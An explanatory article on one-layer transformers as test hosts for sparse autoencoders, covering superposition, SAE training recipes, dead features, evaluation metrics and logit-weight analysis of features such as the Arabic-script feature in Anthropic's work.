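# One-layer transformers as test models for sparse autoencoders

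## What these models are and why researchers chose them

A one-layer transformer is a very small language model with the same kinds of parts as a large one. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. It has one attention block, which moves information between positions, followed by one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. Large language models stack dozens of these pairs. A model with only one pair predicts text badly, and researchers usually train one to study it.

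Much of the research on one-layer transformers concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that takes the internal activations of a language model, called the host model, and rewrites them as a sum of a few learned directions. The aim is to turn activations, which people can't read directly, into components they can describe. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, made one-layer hosts well known.

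### The path of one token

The main host in that study, labelled A, looks up each token in an embedding table and gets a vector of 128 numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, a running total to which each later block adds its output. The attention block compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the stream. Without this step, the model could use only the current token.

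Next comes the MLP. A matrix, the up-projection, turns the 128 numbers into 512 weighted sums, and each sum passes through an activation function. In model A this function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each of the 512 units is a neuron, and their values after the ReLU are the MLP activations. A second matrix, the down-projection, turns these back into 128 numbers, the MLP output, which the model adds to the residual stream. With r for the stream after attention, and leaving out some constant terms:

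x = ReLU(W_up · norm(r) + c)

r′ = r + W_down · x

logits = W_unembed · norm(r′)

Here "norm" means layer norm, which subtracts the mean of the 128 numbers and rescales the results to a standard size. The last matrix, the unembedding, produces a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Only two matrices, an addition and one layer norm separate the MLP activations x from the logits, whereas a deeper model would have further attention and MLP blocks in between.

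### Neurons that respond to too many things

Many neurons in the MLP are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't understand the MLP just by listing what each neuron detects. One neuron in the Anthropic model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

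One candidate explanation is superposition. A model may need to keep track of more variables (called true features here) than it has neurons. It can still represent them all by giving each one its own combination of neurons, that is, its own direction in the space of activations. For example, two dimensions can hold three true features if each is represented by an arrow at 120 degrees to the other two. If only one feature is active, the direction of the resulting vector identifies it. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the information is lost. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the many true features are active on any given token. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) showed that small artificial networks learn such arrangements when the variables useful to them are sparse in the training data.

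No single neuron in model A represents Arabic script, for example, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Bricken and colleagues found a direction that responds mostly to Arabic script, which accounts for 81% of the tokens that activate it. At least 27 neurons contribute to this direction with weights of magnitude 0.1 or more, and the three weights largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activity follows the direction most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part, so someone who inspected only neurons would have missed the direction.

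Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. The Anthropic team had first hoped to train models with no superposition, and went as far as models in which only one neuron is active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. For example, a single on-off neuron might have to help predict the next token in four equally common, mutually exclusive situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is active only in A, the model predicts perfectly there but splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ · ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is active in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Language models are trained to reduce this kind of loss, which makes the polysemantic neuron the better solution. The team therefore concluded that changing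 the architecture would not produce fully readable neurons, and turned to decomposing models after training.

### Why the MLP needs decomposing

An earlier Anthropic paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, analyzed one-layer models that have attention but no MLP, without having to interpret their hidden activations. If the attention weights are held fixed, everything else between an input token and the logits is essentially matrix multiplication. Multiplying the matrices together gives a large table of how much each earlier token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The table's rows and columns are tokens, which a person can read. Separate tables describe when a position attends to which earlier token.

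An MLP's output can't be split into separate contributions from each input, because the ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs. For example, if a neuron has a threshold of 1 and two inputs that each contribute 0.6, it outputs zero when only one input is present and 0.2 when both are. A table with one entry per input can't record this, because each input's effect depends on the other. With 512 neurons, and inputs that already mix the current token with its context, there are far too many combinations to list. Bricken and colleagues call the one-layer transformer with an MLP, in some sense, "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

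What remains is to split the activations themselves into parts. The SAE's idea fits in one line:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

The vector x holds the MLP activations on one token, 512 numbers in model A. Each dᵢ is a direction of length one in the same space, and b is a constant offset. The activation fᵢ, which is never negative, gives the strength of direction i on this token and should be zero for most i. In SAE research, a feature is a direction together with its activation, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The SAE learns the dictionary as it is trained to reproduce x accurately under a penalty on feature activity.

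If superposition is real, the dictionary needs more directions than there are neurons. The Anthropic team trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features and spent most of their analysis on one with 4,096, eight times the number of neurons. Because there are more unknowns than equations, x alone does not determine the fᵢ, and the problem is solvable only if most of them are required to be zero. Even a good fit does not prove that the model itself works with these directions. The team left open whether models are in some deep sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

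### From artificial data to a language model

The 2022 paper on toy models named dictionary learning, the general term for finding such a set of directions, as one possible solution to superposition. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published a test of the simplest version in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Conjecture, an AI safety company, then had a policy of releasing quick and unpolished results, which Sharkey later defended.

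The researchers began with artificial data built from known directions. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and generated each data point by adding up an average of five of them at random strengths. Some directions occurred more often than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained SAEs on the sums alone and looked for the closest match to each true direction in the learned dictionary. They were slightly surprised that the SAEs recovered the directions almost completely, provided that the weight on the sparsity penalty was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3. Dictionaries with one to eight times the true number of directions worked, although larger ones needed a stronger penalty.

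The true features of a language model are unknown, so the researchers looked for signs of success that didn't require knowing them. Their best idea was to compare dictionaries with each other. Two SAEs that have both found the true features should agree, since only one dictionary is correct and incorrect ones can differ in many ways. The researchers also counted the SAE units that never activate, because in the artificial data these appeared once the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. Finally, they looked for flat stretches in the loss as the penalty increased.

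On a real language model these signs were weak. Agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match, and even a dictionary of more than 100,000 features had no dead units. Conjecture guessed, with heavy caveats, that the model might have over 100,000 true features. Sharkey later regretted publishing this figure because many readers took it more seriously than he had intended. He called the language-model results underwhelming and suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough. *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* gives some support to that suspicion. It used a far smaller model, with a residual stream of 16 numbers and 64 neurons per MLP, and its plots looked much more like those from artificial data. It very tentatively put the number of features in one layer at between 512 and 1,024, and estimated that about 600 were easy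 to label. One of these marked the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* then reproduced the core results in a model with a residual stream of 32 numbers.

Sharkey's team at Conjecture used a six-layer transformer, although Bricken and colleagues write that it had one layer. The mistake may have arisen because the autoencoder had a single layer. The transformer had 31 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 numbers and 1,024 neurons in each MLP, and the plots discussed in the team's report come from its second layer. The tiny model in the follow-up also had six layers. Conjecture's researchers simplified their model by making it narrow, whereas Anthropic's simplified theirs mainly by making it shallow.

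### The case for a single layer

Anthropic's reasons for choosing one layer were practical, and they are not equally strong.

A small model probably has fewer true features than a large one, so a small dictionary might cover them all. However, Bricken and colleagues kept finding more and rarer features as they enlarged the dictionary, up to 131,072 features, and concluded that they had probably not exhausted the model. Small dictionaries also train quickly, which matters when researchers don't yet know the right settings and must retrain to test each change. The SAE with 4,096 features on model A has about 4 million weights. By Bricken and colleagues' estimate, an SAE with a hundred times as many features as neurons, trained on an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters.

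Training a one-layer transformer also takes little compute, so researchers can continue for far longer than would normally make sense. The team trained models A and B on 100 billion tokens each, and hypothesised that such overtraining might give cleaner representations in superposition. This hypothesis is a weaker reason for choosing one-layer models than the savings in computation.

The strongest reason for choosing these models is the short path from the MLP to the output. Apart from the rescaling in the final layer norm, every step after x is linear, so a feature that is twice as active changes the logits by about twice as much. Researchers can therefore work out both when a feature is active and how it affects the prediction. This lets them check the SAE against the logits, which are not used to train it. If a feature that is active on Arabic text also raises the logits of Arabic tokens,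 the agreement did not come from the training objective. For larger models, the same team had only heuristic arguments that stronger activations have larger effects.

Bricken and colleagues pointed out a drawback of this convenience. If everything downstream of the MLP is nearly linear, training particularly favors representing things as linear directions, which are what an SAE is designed to find. SAEs may therefore succeed on one-layer models partly because these models suit the method, which makes the results less likely to hold for deeper models. Bricken and colleagues were reassured by contemporary work that had found interpretable features in multilayer transformers. That work addresses the worry that SAEs work only on one-layer models, but it remains unclear which of the detailed findings depend on the short path to the output.

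### The host models

Three sets of one-layer hosts recur in this work.

| Host model | Size of the layer | What the SAEs reconstruct | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (Anthropic) | residual stream of 128, 512 ReLU neurons | MLP activations | detailed study of features, 2023 |
| GELU-1L (Neel Nanda) | residual stream of 512, 2,048 GELU neurons | MLP activations; in later work the residual stream | replication, comparison of SAE methods |
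| tiny-stories-1L-21M | residual stream of 1,024 | MLP output | SAE tutorial |

Models A and B differ only in the random seed that set their initial weights, so researchers can check whether a feature found in one also appears in the other. The team trained both on the Pile, a large public collection of text, rather than on Anthropic's internal data so that others could reproduce the experiments.

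GELU-1L is named after its activation function, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, had released the model openly, and he used it to replicate the Anthropic study in a comment published alongside the study. He reported that the core results held up and that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. Because anyone could download the model and his trained SAEs, GELU-1L became convenient for testing changes to the method. For example, *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* ranks five ingredients of SAE training based on experiments with this model.

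The TinyStories model was trained on short stories in very simple English. *Training SAEs*, a documentation page for the SAELens software library, uses this model in its sample run. The run trains an SAE with 16,384 features on about 123 million tokens, while the Anthropic team used 8 billion activation vectors to train theirs.

An SAE on the MLP activations and an SAE on the MLP output (third column of the table) have different tasks. In model A the down-projection turns 512 numbers into 128, so at least 384 independent directions in the activations have no effect on anything that follows. An SAE on the activations has to reproduce those directions too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes the same distinction between MLP activations and MLP output, and *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) reports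 that SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of the same layer capture different features. Results from two SAEs on GELU-1L are therefore not necessarily comparable.

Researchers still use one-layer models, but in a smaller role. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025, published at ICML 2026), Gadgil, Lin and Lee tested whether several SAEs together do better than one large SAE with the same total number of features. They used three models, GELU-1L, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2-2B, of which GELU-1L was the smallest. The ensembles improved reconstruction on all three, but each model was paired with a different type of SAE, so differences between the models' results can't be attributed to depth alone.

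Other recent work starts with deeper models. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) used a four-layer TinyStories model for its preliminary experiments on language, and the models whose depth *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists range from six layers, in Pythia-70M, to 32. Compute requirements may partly explain this shift. The compute needed to train an SAE depends on the width of the vectors it reconstructs, and the residual stream of Pythia-70M is 512 numbers wide, the same as in GELU-1L. For an SAE on the residual stream, the extra layers somewhat increase the compute needed to collect activations but don't make the SAE larger.

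## How the autoencoder is trained

An SAE learns from stored activation vectors while the host model's weights stay fixed. Bricken and colleagues ran their one-layer transformer on 40 million contexts (stretches of text) from the Pile and recorded the MLP activations at every token. They sampled 250 tokens from each context, which gave 10 billion vectors, and shuffled them so that each training batch mixed many texts. At each of one million training steps, the SAE processed 8,192 vectors, and Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, adjusted its weights. Training used about 8.2 billion vectors and never repeated one, which the team considered important for the best results. They also judged subjectively that more data made features "sharper".

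### The network and its loss

The SAE consists of an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which adds the features' directions back together:

x̄ = x − b_d

f = ReLU(W_e x̄ + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The last line, which gives the reconstruction x̂, is the earlier sum of weighted directions in matrix form: the columns of W_d are the directions dᵢ, and b_d is the constant offset b. W_e has one row per feature, and n below is the number of MLP activations in x. The bias b_e has one number per feature and shifts the point at which that feature becomes active. For a single token, the loss is

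loss = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature activations. Ideally the penalty would depend on the number of active features, but that number changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. The L1 penalty uses the sum instead because it changes smoothly, and minimising it also drives many of the activations to exactly zero.

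For example, if the activations (after subtracting b_d) consist of one feature with a direction of length one and strength a, the loss is (a − f)²/n + λf. It is smallest at f = a − nλ/2, or at f = 0 if a is less than nλ/2. The penalty removes weak activations, as intended, but it also makes every strong activation too small by nλ/2, a side effect called shrinkage.

The n in this result arises because Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the n elements but sum the L1 penalty. Their text explains this, though their printed formula has a plain squared length for the error. Multiplying the loss by n gives an equivalent loss with a summed error and a penalty coefficient of nλ. With λ = 0.004, a value the team used, nλ is about 2 for a host with 512 neurons and about 8 for one with 2,048, such as GELU-1L. Copying λ to a host of a different width therefore changes the balance between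 accuracy and sparsity. In the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, the team described a later recipe that sums the squared errors and rescales the data so that the average vector has length √n. This was meant to give the same λ the same effect in hosts of different sizes.

### Changes to the standard autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues made several changes to a textbook autoencoder. They introduced the changes at different times and did not rigorously test each one in isolation, so their reasons for making them rest partly on intuition and anecdotal evidence.

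The first change is to subtract the bias b_d from the input before encoding. The team starts b_d at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Without this subtraction, the SAE failed to reproduce the expected solutions on toy problems. The subtraction doesn't let the network compute anything new, because W_e(x − b_d) + b_e equals W_e x plus a constant, which b_e could provide alone. The benefit must therefore come from where training starts and how it proceeds.

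Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain when the starting point matters. Let μ be the average activation vector and w a feature's row in the encoder. With all biases at zero, the feature's input to the ReLU is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first part is the same on every token. If it is large and negative, the ReLU outputs zero whatever the text, and the feature receives no gradient. The risk depends on γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Simon and colleagues derive that the share of features dead at the start is about Φ(−C/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 vectors. This share is almost zero for γ = 1 and about a third for γ = 10. Subtracting the mean reduced it from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3,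 a model of protein structure. The language models in their comparison were much less affected, and the researchers could train an SAE with no dead features for each of them. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe omits the subtraction before encoding.

The team also keeps every direction in the dictionary at length one. Without this constraint, an SAE could halve all its feature activations and double the lengths of the directions, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The simplest fix is to rescale the directions after each step, but Adam's running averages of past gradients would then include changes in length that the rescaling had undone. Bricken and colleagues instead remove the part of each gradient parallel to the direction before taking the step, which gave a small but real reduction in loss. The later Anthropic recipe lets the lengths vary and multiplies each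 feature's penalty by the length of its direction, so shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match no longer lowers the penalty. The team believed this was its most important change since 2023.

### Why the encoder and decoder differ

Bricken and colleagues let the SAE learn its encoder and decoder weights independently, because the best vector for detecting a feature isn't always the feature's own direction. Many autoencoders with one hidden layer instead tie their weights, making the encoder the transpose of the decoder, so that the same vector is used to detect a feature and to represent it.

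Suppose that two features have the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and that only the second is active, at strength 1. A tied encoder would compute d₁ · d₂ = 0.8 for the first feature, a strong false positive unless a bias suppresses it. The encoder vector e₁ = (1, −4/3) avoids this because its product with d₁ is 1 and its product with d₂ is 0, so it measures only the first feature. Its cosine similarity with d₁ is only 0.6. Overlaps like the one between d₁ and d₂ are unavoidable because superposition puts more directions into a space than can be perpendicular. Model A's SAE has three features with very similar directions for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Their encoder vectors point further apart than their directions do, which helps to distinguish the features.

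In Neel Nanda's replication on GELU-1L, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was 0.5, excluding a large group of very rare features. The two vectors are clearly related, but they differ when training doesn't force them to be the same.

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue that this freedom also has a drawback. They measured the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors in newer SAEs and found two groups, one near 1 and one near 0. They regard the group near 0 as uninterpretable noise. The inner product correlated at 0.65 with how well a second SAE rediscovered the feature, but only at 0.32 with an automated interpretability score, so it predicts reproducibility better than interpretability. To remedy the problem, they fix the inner product at exactly 1 for every feature. This constraint is looser than tying the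 weights, since the vector e₁ above satisfies it despite its cosine of 0.6.

### Resampling dead features

During training, some features stop activating. Once a feature is zero on every input, its encoder weights receive no gradient and it can't recover on its own. The recipe restarts such features through a procedure called neuron resampling, where "neuron" means a hidden unit of the SAE:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the features that haven't activated in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors.
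2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random sample of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss, so that an input with twice the loss is four times as likely to be drawn.
4. For each dead feature, draw one input, scale it to length one and make it the feature's new direction in the decoder.
5. Use the same vector for the encoder, scaled to 0.2 times the average length of the live features' encoder vectors, and set the feature's encoder bias to zero.
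6. Reset Adam's running averages for all the weights that changed.

The restarted features thus begin where the current dictionary does worst. Their small encoder weights make them respond weakly at first, so they disturb the rest of the network less. All four resamplings fall within the first tenth of training, which leaves 900,000 steps for the new features to settle. Bricken and colleagues found that the procedure worked better than either doing nothing or restarting dead features with ordinary random weights. It still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training diverged if they resampled too often.

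### L0 and loss recovered

The training loss is a poor guide to whether an SAE is useful, and its value changes with λ. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single better measure and found none. Instead, they inspected features by hand, measured how often features activate, and used several numerical scores, two of which have become standard.

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. If 10, 14, 8 and 12 features are active on four tokens, L0 is 11. Loss recovered measures how well the host model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real MLP activations:

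loss recovered = (loss without MLP − loss with SAE) / (loss without MLP − normal loss)

"Without MLP" means that researchers set the MLP activations to zero. Suppose the host's loss is normally 3.0, 3.5 without the MLP, and 3.1 with the reconstruction. The SAE then recovers 0.4 of a possible 0.5, or 80%. A larger dictionary or a smaller λ usually raises loss recovered, but a smaller λ also raises L0, so the two numbers are informative only together.

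A/1, Anthropic's main SAE with 4,096 features, recovers 79% of the loss. A/5, with the same λ and 131,072 features, recovers 94.5%. These percentages overstate how good the SAEs are, because deleting the MLP is a weak baseline. The host was never trained without its MLP and may do especially badly without it. In the example above, if deleting the MLP had raised the loss to 5.0 instead of 3.5, the same reconstruction would have scored 95%. Figures from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team show how large this effect can be. Their SAE on the residual stream of GPT-2 XL, a much larger model, raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 16%. Because setting the residual stream to zero gives a loss above 10, this counts as about 97.5% recovered.

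Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their percentages were probably overestimates. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high values by training a new transformer with a small MLP. A substitute for the original layer could therefore score 79% and still be quite crude.

Good values of L0 and loss recovered don't guarantee readable features. In the February issue, Anthropic reported trying to fix shrinkage, which the team partly blamed for the low loss recovered, by replacing the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function. This penalty levels off for strong activations and so stops pushing them down. The new SAEs achieved better combinations of L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their features were much harder to interpret. Many features were active far too often, some on more than 10% of tokens. The team couldn't correct this and set the penalty aside.

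### Which parts of the recipe matter

Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, made the ranking mentioned earlier of five training ingredients on GELU-1L. He judged each ingredient by its effect on L0 and loss recovered.

Dictionary size came first. Wider SAEs gave a much better combination of the two scores. Conmy worried about drawing conclusions from an SAE that recovers only 79%, and he wanted more than 90% because the baseline was weak.

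Resampling came second. In almost all his runs, the loss recovered jumped at the resampling steps, while L0 rose sharply but soon fell to slightly above its earlier value. On several SAEs with about 131,000 features, he compared a version of Anthropic's procedure with plain random restarts. The random restarts gave a slightly lower L0 but recovered much less of the loss, which supports seeding new features from badly reconstructed inputs.

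The third ingredient was a repeated learning-rate warm-up, which was not in the Anthropic recipe. At the start of training and after each resampling, Conmy cut the learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps) to a tenth of its normal value and raised it back over 1,000 steps. This improved the loss recovered by his largest SAEs.

The fourth factor was the learning rate itself. At lower rates, features died more slowly, but the runs seemed to end with more active features and no gain in loss recovered. Bricken and colleagues had found that lower rates worked better given enough steps. Conmy stopped these runs very early, so the two results may not conflict.

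Conmy normally shuffled tokens in a buffer of about 524,000 and expected training to suffer without this step. Instead, the three SAEs he trained without shuffling were among his best on L0 and loss recovered. His data loader still randomised the order of documents, but consecutive tokens from the same document stayed together in a batch, which Anthropic's shuffling prevents. Conmy did not recommend dropping the step, and an early test on another model gave an ambiguous result.

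Conmy presented all this as a list of guesses, and the experiments were small. Most runs used about 245 million tokens, roughly 3% of Anthropic's total. With batches of 4,096, that is about 60,000 steps, so most runs ended before the resamplings planned for steps 75,000 and 100,000. He thought longer training would not change the ranking, because both scores had mostly levelled off. He did not measure interpretability, and he suspected that many features in the unshuffled SAEs respond only to single tokens. The shuffling result is therefore evidence about reconstruction and sparsity, but provides little evidence about the quality of the features.

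### Dead and ultralow-density features

Even with resampling, 168 of the 4,096 features in A/1 were dead, meaning they were active on none of 100 million tokens. Another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues call these 292 ultralow-density features, where density is the share of tokens on which a feature is active. They excluded both groups, 11% of the dictionary, from their analysis.

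The team treated the very rare features separately because they form a distinct group rather than the tail of a smooth distribution. In one of the SAEs, a histogram of feature densities had one peak at around one token in 10 million and another at around one in 100,000. Almost all the features around the second peak were interpretable, and almost none around the first were. When the two groups overlapped, the team could still separate them by also using each feature's bias and the inner product of its encoder and decoder vectors. Brzozowski and Chung later constrained this inner product.

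Nanda's SAE on GELU-1L had a much larger group of this kind. About 60% of its features were ultralow-density, and none were completely dead. His cutoff was one token in 10,000, a hundred times higher than Anthropic's, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but his histogram also had two distinct peaks. He suspected that the difference came from restarting features with plain random weights, and Conmy's comparison makes this plausible. Removing the rare features lowered the reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

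Nanda also found that the encoder vectors of these ultralow-density features were nearly identical. 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average, and on one input 95% of the features were active at once. Their decoder vectors had no such common direction. When he trained a second SAE from a different random seed, the average encoder direction of its ultralow-density features had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with that of the first. Because the two matched so closely, Nanda guessed that the direction reflected something real in the host model rather than an accident of initialization, though he could not find a meaning for it. He then trained an SAE whose weights had to be perpendicular to this direction, and a new group of ultralow-density features formed that shared a different direction.

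A reader of Nanda's report suggested that these features were dying. Each time a useless feature activates, the L1 penalty weakens its activation, so the feature becomes steadily rarer without reaching a stable density. Bricken and colleagues had also found that more of these features died with longer training. Dying would explain why the features are rare, but not why they share an encoder direction.

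Anthropic's February 2024 note proposed an explanation for that too. Some of the host's neurons are only weakly active on any text. After the SAE subtracts b_d, such a neuron gives the encoder nearly the same nonzero number on every token. An encoder weight of the opposite sign turns this number into a constant negative contribution, which has the same effect as lowering the bias. When the penalty pushes a useless feature towards zero, gradient descent therefore lowers its bias and also builds up these weights, while the weights on all other neurons shrink. Every useless feature ends up with the same encoder vector, concentrated on the weakly active neurons. The decoder vectors stay random because the features never learned a useful direction. Since the weakly active neurons belong to the host, this would also explain why two SAEs with different seeds agree. Anthropic confirmed some implications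 of the account on larger models, but presented it as preliminary. If it is right, the shared direction is a by-product of the training method, and the underlying problem is that the L1 penalty kills features before they become useful.

### What later methods do about dead features

In the January issue, Anthropic wrote that more than half the features in a very large SAE could easily die despite resampling. The team proposed ghost grads, a method that adds a second pass through the SAE using only the dead features. In this pass an exponential function replaces the ReLU, so even a strongly negative input gives some output and gradient. An extra loss term trains the dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. This left few or no dead features but took roughly twice the compute.

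By February, Anthropic had found that ghost grads gave a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones, and researchers at Google DeepMind found that they did worse than resampling. In March, Anthropic reported that after other changes to training, several of its earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference. The April recipe uses neither resampling nor ghost grads, because less than 1% of features are dead at the end of training. It raises λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of steps, which gives features time to become useful before the full penalty applies. It also starts the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, although the two can then diverge, and uses a default learning rate of 0.00005, down from 0.001 in 2023. On a one-layer model, SAEs with 131,072 features recovered 91.4% of the loss with an L0 of 20, 96.4% with an L0 of 39 and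 98.3% with an L0 of 100. Anthropic warned that L0 can be unstable. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many features reduced L0 by 30% but barely changed the reconstruction error.

A still later recipe in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds a small penalty whenever a feature is inactive. The penalty grows with the distance between the feature's input and its activation threshold, so an inactive feature always has a gradient pushing it toward activation. Anthropic found this extremely helpful. Brzozowski and Chung instead try to prevent feature death by fixing the inner product of encoder and decoder. In their tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, roughly 20% of features were dead in standard SAEs with about 4,000 features. The constraint reduced this to almost none without resampling or an extra loss term.

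Dead features are still common, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). How common they are depends on how "dead" is defined. The survey gives the example of counting a feature as dead if it is active on fewer than 0.01% of tokens, and adds that the threshold should vary with the setting. That threshold would be far too high for Anthropic's one-layer SAEs, because it would count the features active on about one token in 100,000 as dead, and almost all of those were interpretable.

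## How a feature changes the model's prediction

The direction of an SAE feature in model A is a list of 512 numbers, one per neuron, from which a reader can learn very little. In a one-layer transformer, multiplying this direction by a few matrices gives the feature's approximate effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. These effects are the feature's logit weights, and a reader can see from them which tokens the feature makes more or less likely.

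### From a direction to the logits

Bricken and colleagues write vectors as rows, so their products read from left to right. Replacing the MLP activations x with the SAE's sum gives the MLP output as

x W_down ≈ b W_down + Σ fᵢ (dᵢ W_down)

Because the down-projection is linear, each feature adds one fixed vector, dᵢ W_down, to the residual stream, scaled by its activation fᵢ. The final layer norm and the unembedding then turn the stream into logits. The team approximates the layer norm by two fixed matrices, π and L, so the logit weights are

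vᵢ = dᵢ W_down π L W_unembed

W_down turns dᵢ into the 128 numbers that the feature adds to the stream. The projection π subtracts their mean from each one. The diagonal matrix L then multiplies each number by a constant, in place of the layer norm's rescaling. W_unembed turns the results into one number for each token in the vocabulary. When the feature is active at strength fᵢ, it adds about fᵢ times that number to the token's logit.

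Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logit weights have no natural zero. The team shifts each feature's logit weights so that their median is zero. A positive weight therefore means that the feature raises a token's logit relative to the median token's.

An invented model with three neurons, a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of "sea", "sky" and "tax" shows the calculation. Suppose a feature has the direction (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), and the three neurons write (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−6, 0) to the stream. Then

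dᵢ W_down = ⅔ (3, 0) + ⅔ (0, 3) − ⅓ (−6, 0) = (4, 2)

With only two numbers in the stream, subtracting the mean would always leave a number and its negative, so the example skips π. If L halves both numbers, the result is (2, 1). Let the unembedding vectors of the tokens be (1, 1) for "sea", (0, 1) for "sky" and (−1, 2) for "tax":

sea: 2 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 3

sky: 2 · 0 + 1 · 1 = 1

tax: 2 · (−1) + 1 · 2 = 0

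The median is 1, so the logit weights are 2, 0 and −1. The feature promotes "sea" and slightly suppresses "tax". Its negative weight on the third neuron helps promote "sea", because that neuron normally pushes the stream away from "sea".

### Where the linearity fails

The logit weights would describe a feature's effect exactly if not for the layer norm and the softmax. The layer norm divides the whole stream by its standard deviation, which varies from token to token and can change with the feature itself. If a strong activation raises the standard deviation from 2 to 2.5, everything else in the stream contributes 20% less to the logits. But the layer norm divides all 128 numbers by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the feature's own contribution ranks the tokens.

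Because of the softmax, the feature's effect on probabilities depends on the other logits. If the three tokens in the example start with equal logits, "sea" has a probability of 33%. The feature raises this to 84% at strength 1 and to 98% at strength 2, although the change in the logits doubles. If the rest of the model gives "sea" a logit 8 lower than the other two, the feature at strength 1 raises its probability only from about 0.02% to 0.2%.

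SAE training does not use W_down or W_unembed, so logit weights provide an independent check on the SAE's features. The SAE could learn a feature that activates in a clear pattern but has no sensible effect on the output. For example, a feature along a direction that the down-projection discards would have logit weights of zero. If a feature's logit weights match the text that activates it, this is evidence that the later part of the model uses the feature's direction in a corresponding way.

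### Testing the Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues tested this most fully on the feature for Arabic script, which they label A/1/3450 (model A, SAE 1, feature 3450). To check when it is active, they needed an automatic measure of how Arabic a piece of text is. They used a log-likelihood ratio, which Bayes' rule turns into something easy to compute:

score(s) = log [P(s | Arabic) / P(s)] = log [P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)]

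The team sets P(Arabic | s) to 1 if a string s consists entirely of characters from the Unicode blocks for Arabic script, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. With P(Arabic) at 0.0013, for example, an all-Arabic string scores about 6.6 and a string with one Latin letter about −16. A token's score is the highest score among stretches of text that end with it, so an Arabic word can score well even after an English sentence. The team chose a logarithm because features act linearly on the logits, and expected their activations to follow log-likelihoods.

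By this measure, Arabic script is about 600 times as common among the tokens that activate the feature as in the training data. It makes up 81% of the activating tokens overall, rising from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% above a strength of 5. Weak activations are therefore an unreliable sign of Arabic script, but they also change the logits less, and most of the feature's total activation across all tokens comes from Arabic text.

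The feature also misses some Arabic tokens. In a random sample, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another Arabic feature was active on all five. The tokenizer causes further gaps because it often splits an Arabic letter into two tokens, one for each byte of its encoding. A/1/3450 typically responds only to the second token, while a different feature responds to the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the score, with negative scores set to zero, was 0.74. Both false alarms and misses lower this number, so it fits a feature that is specific to Arabic but is one of several that respond to it.

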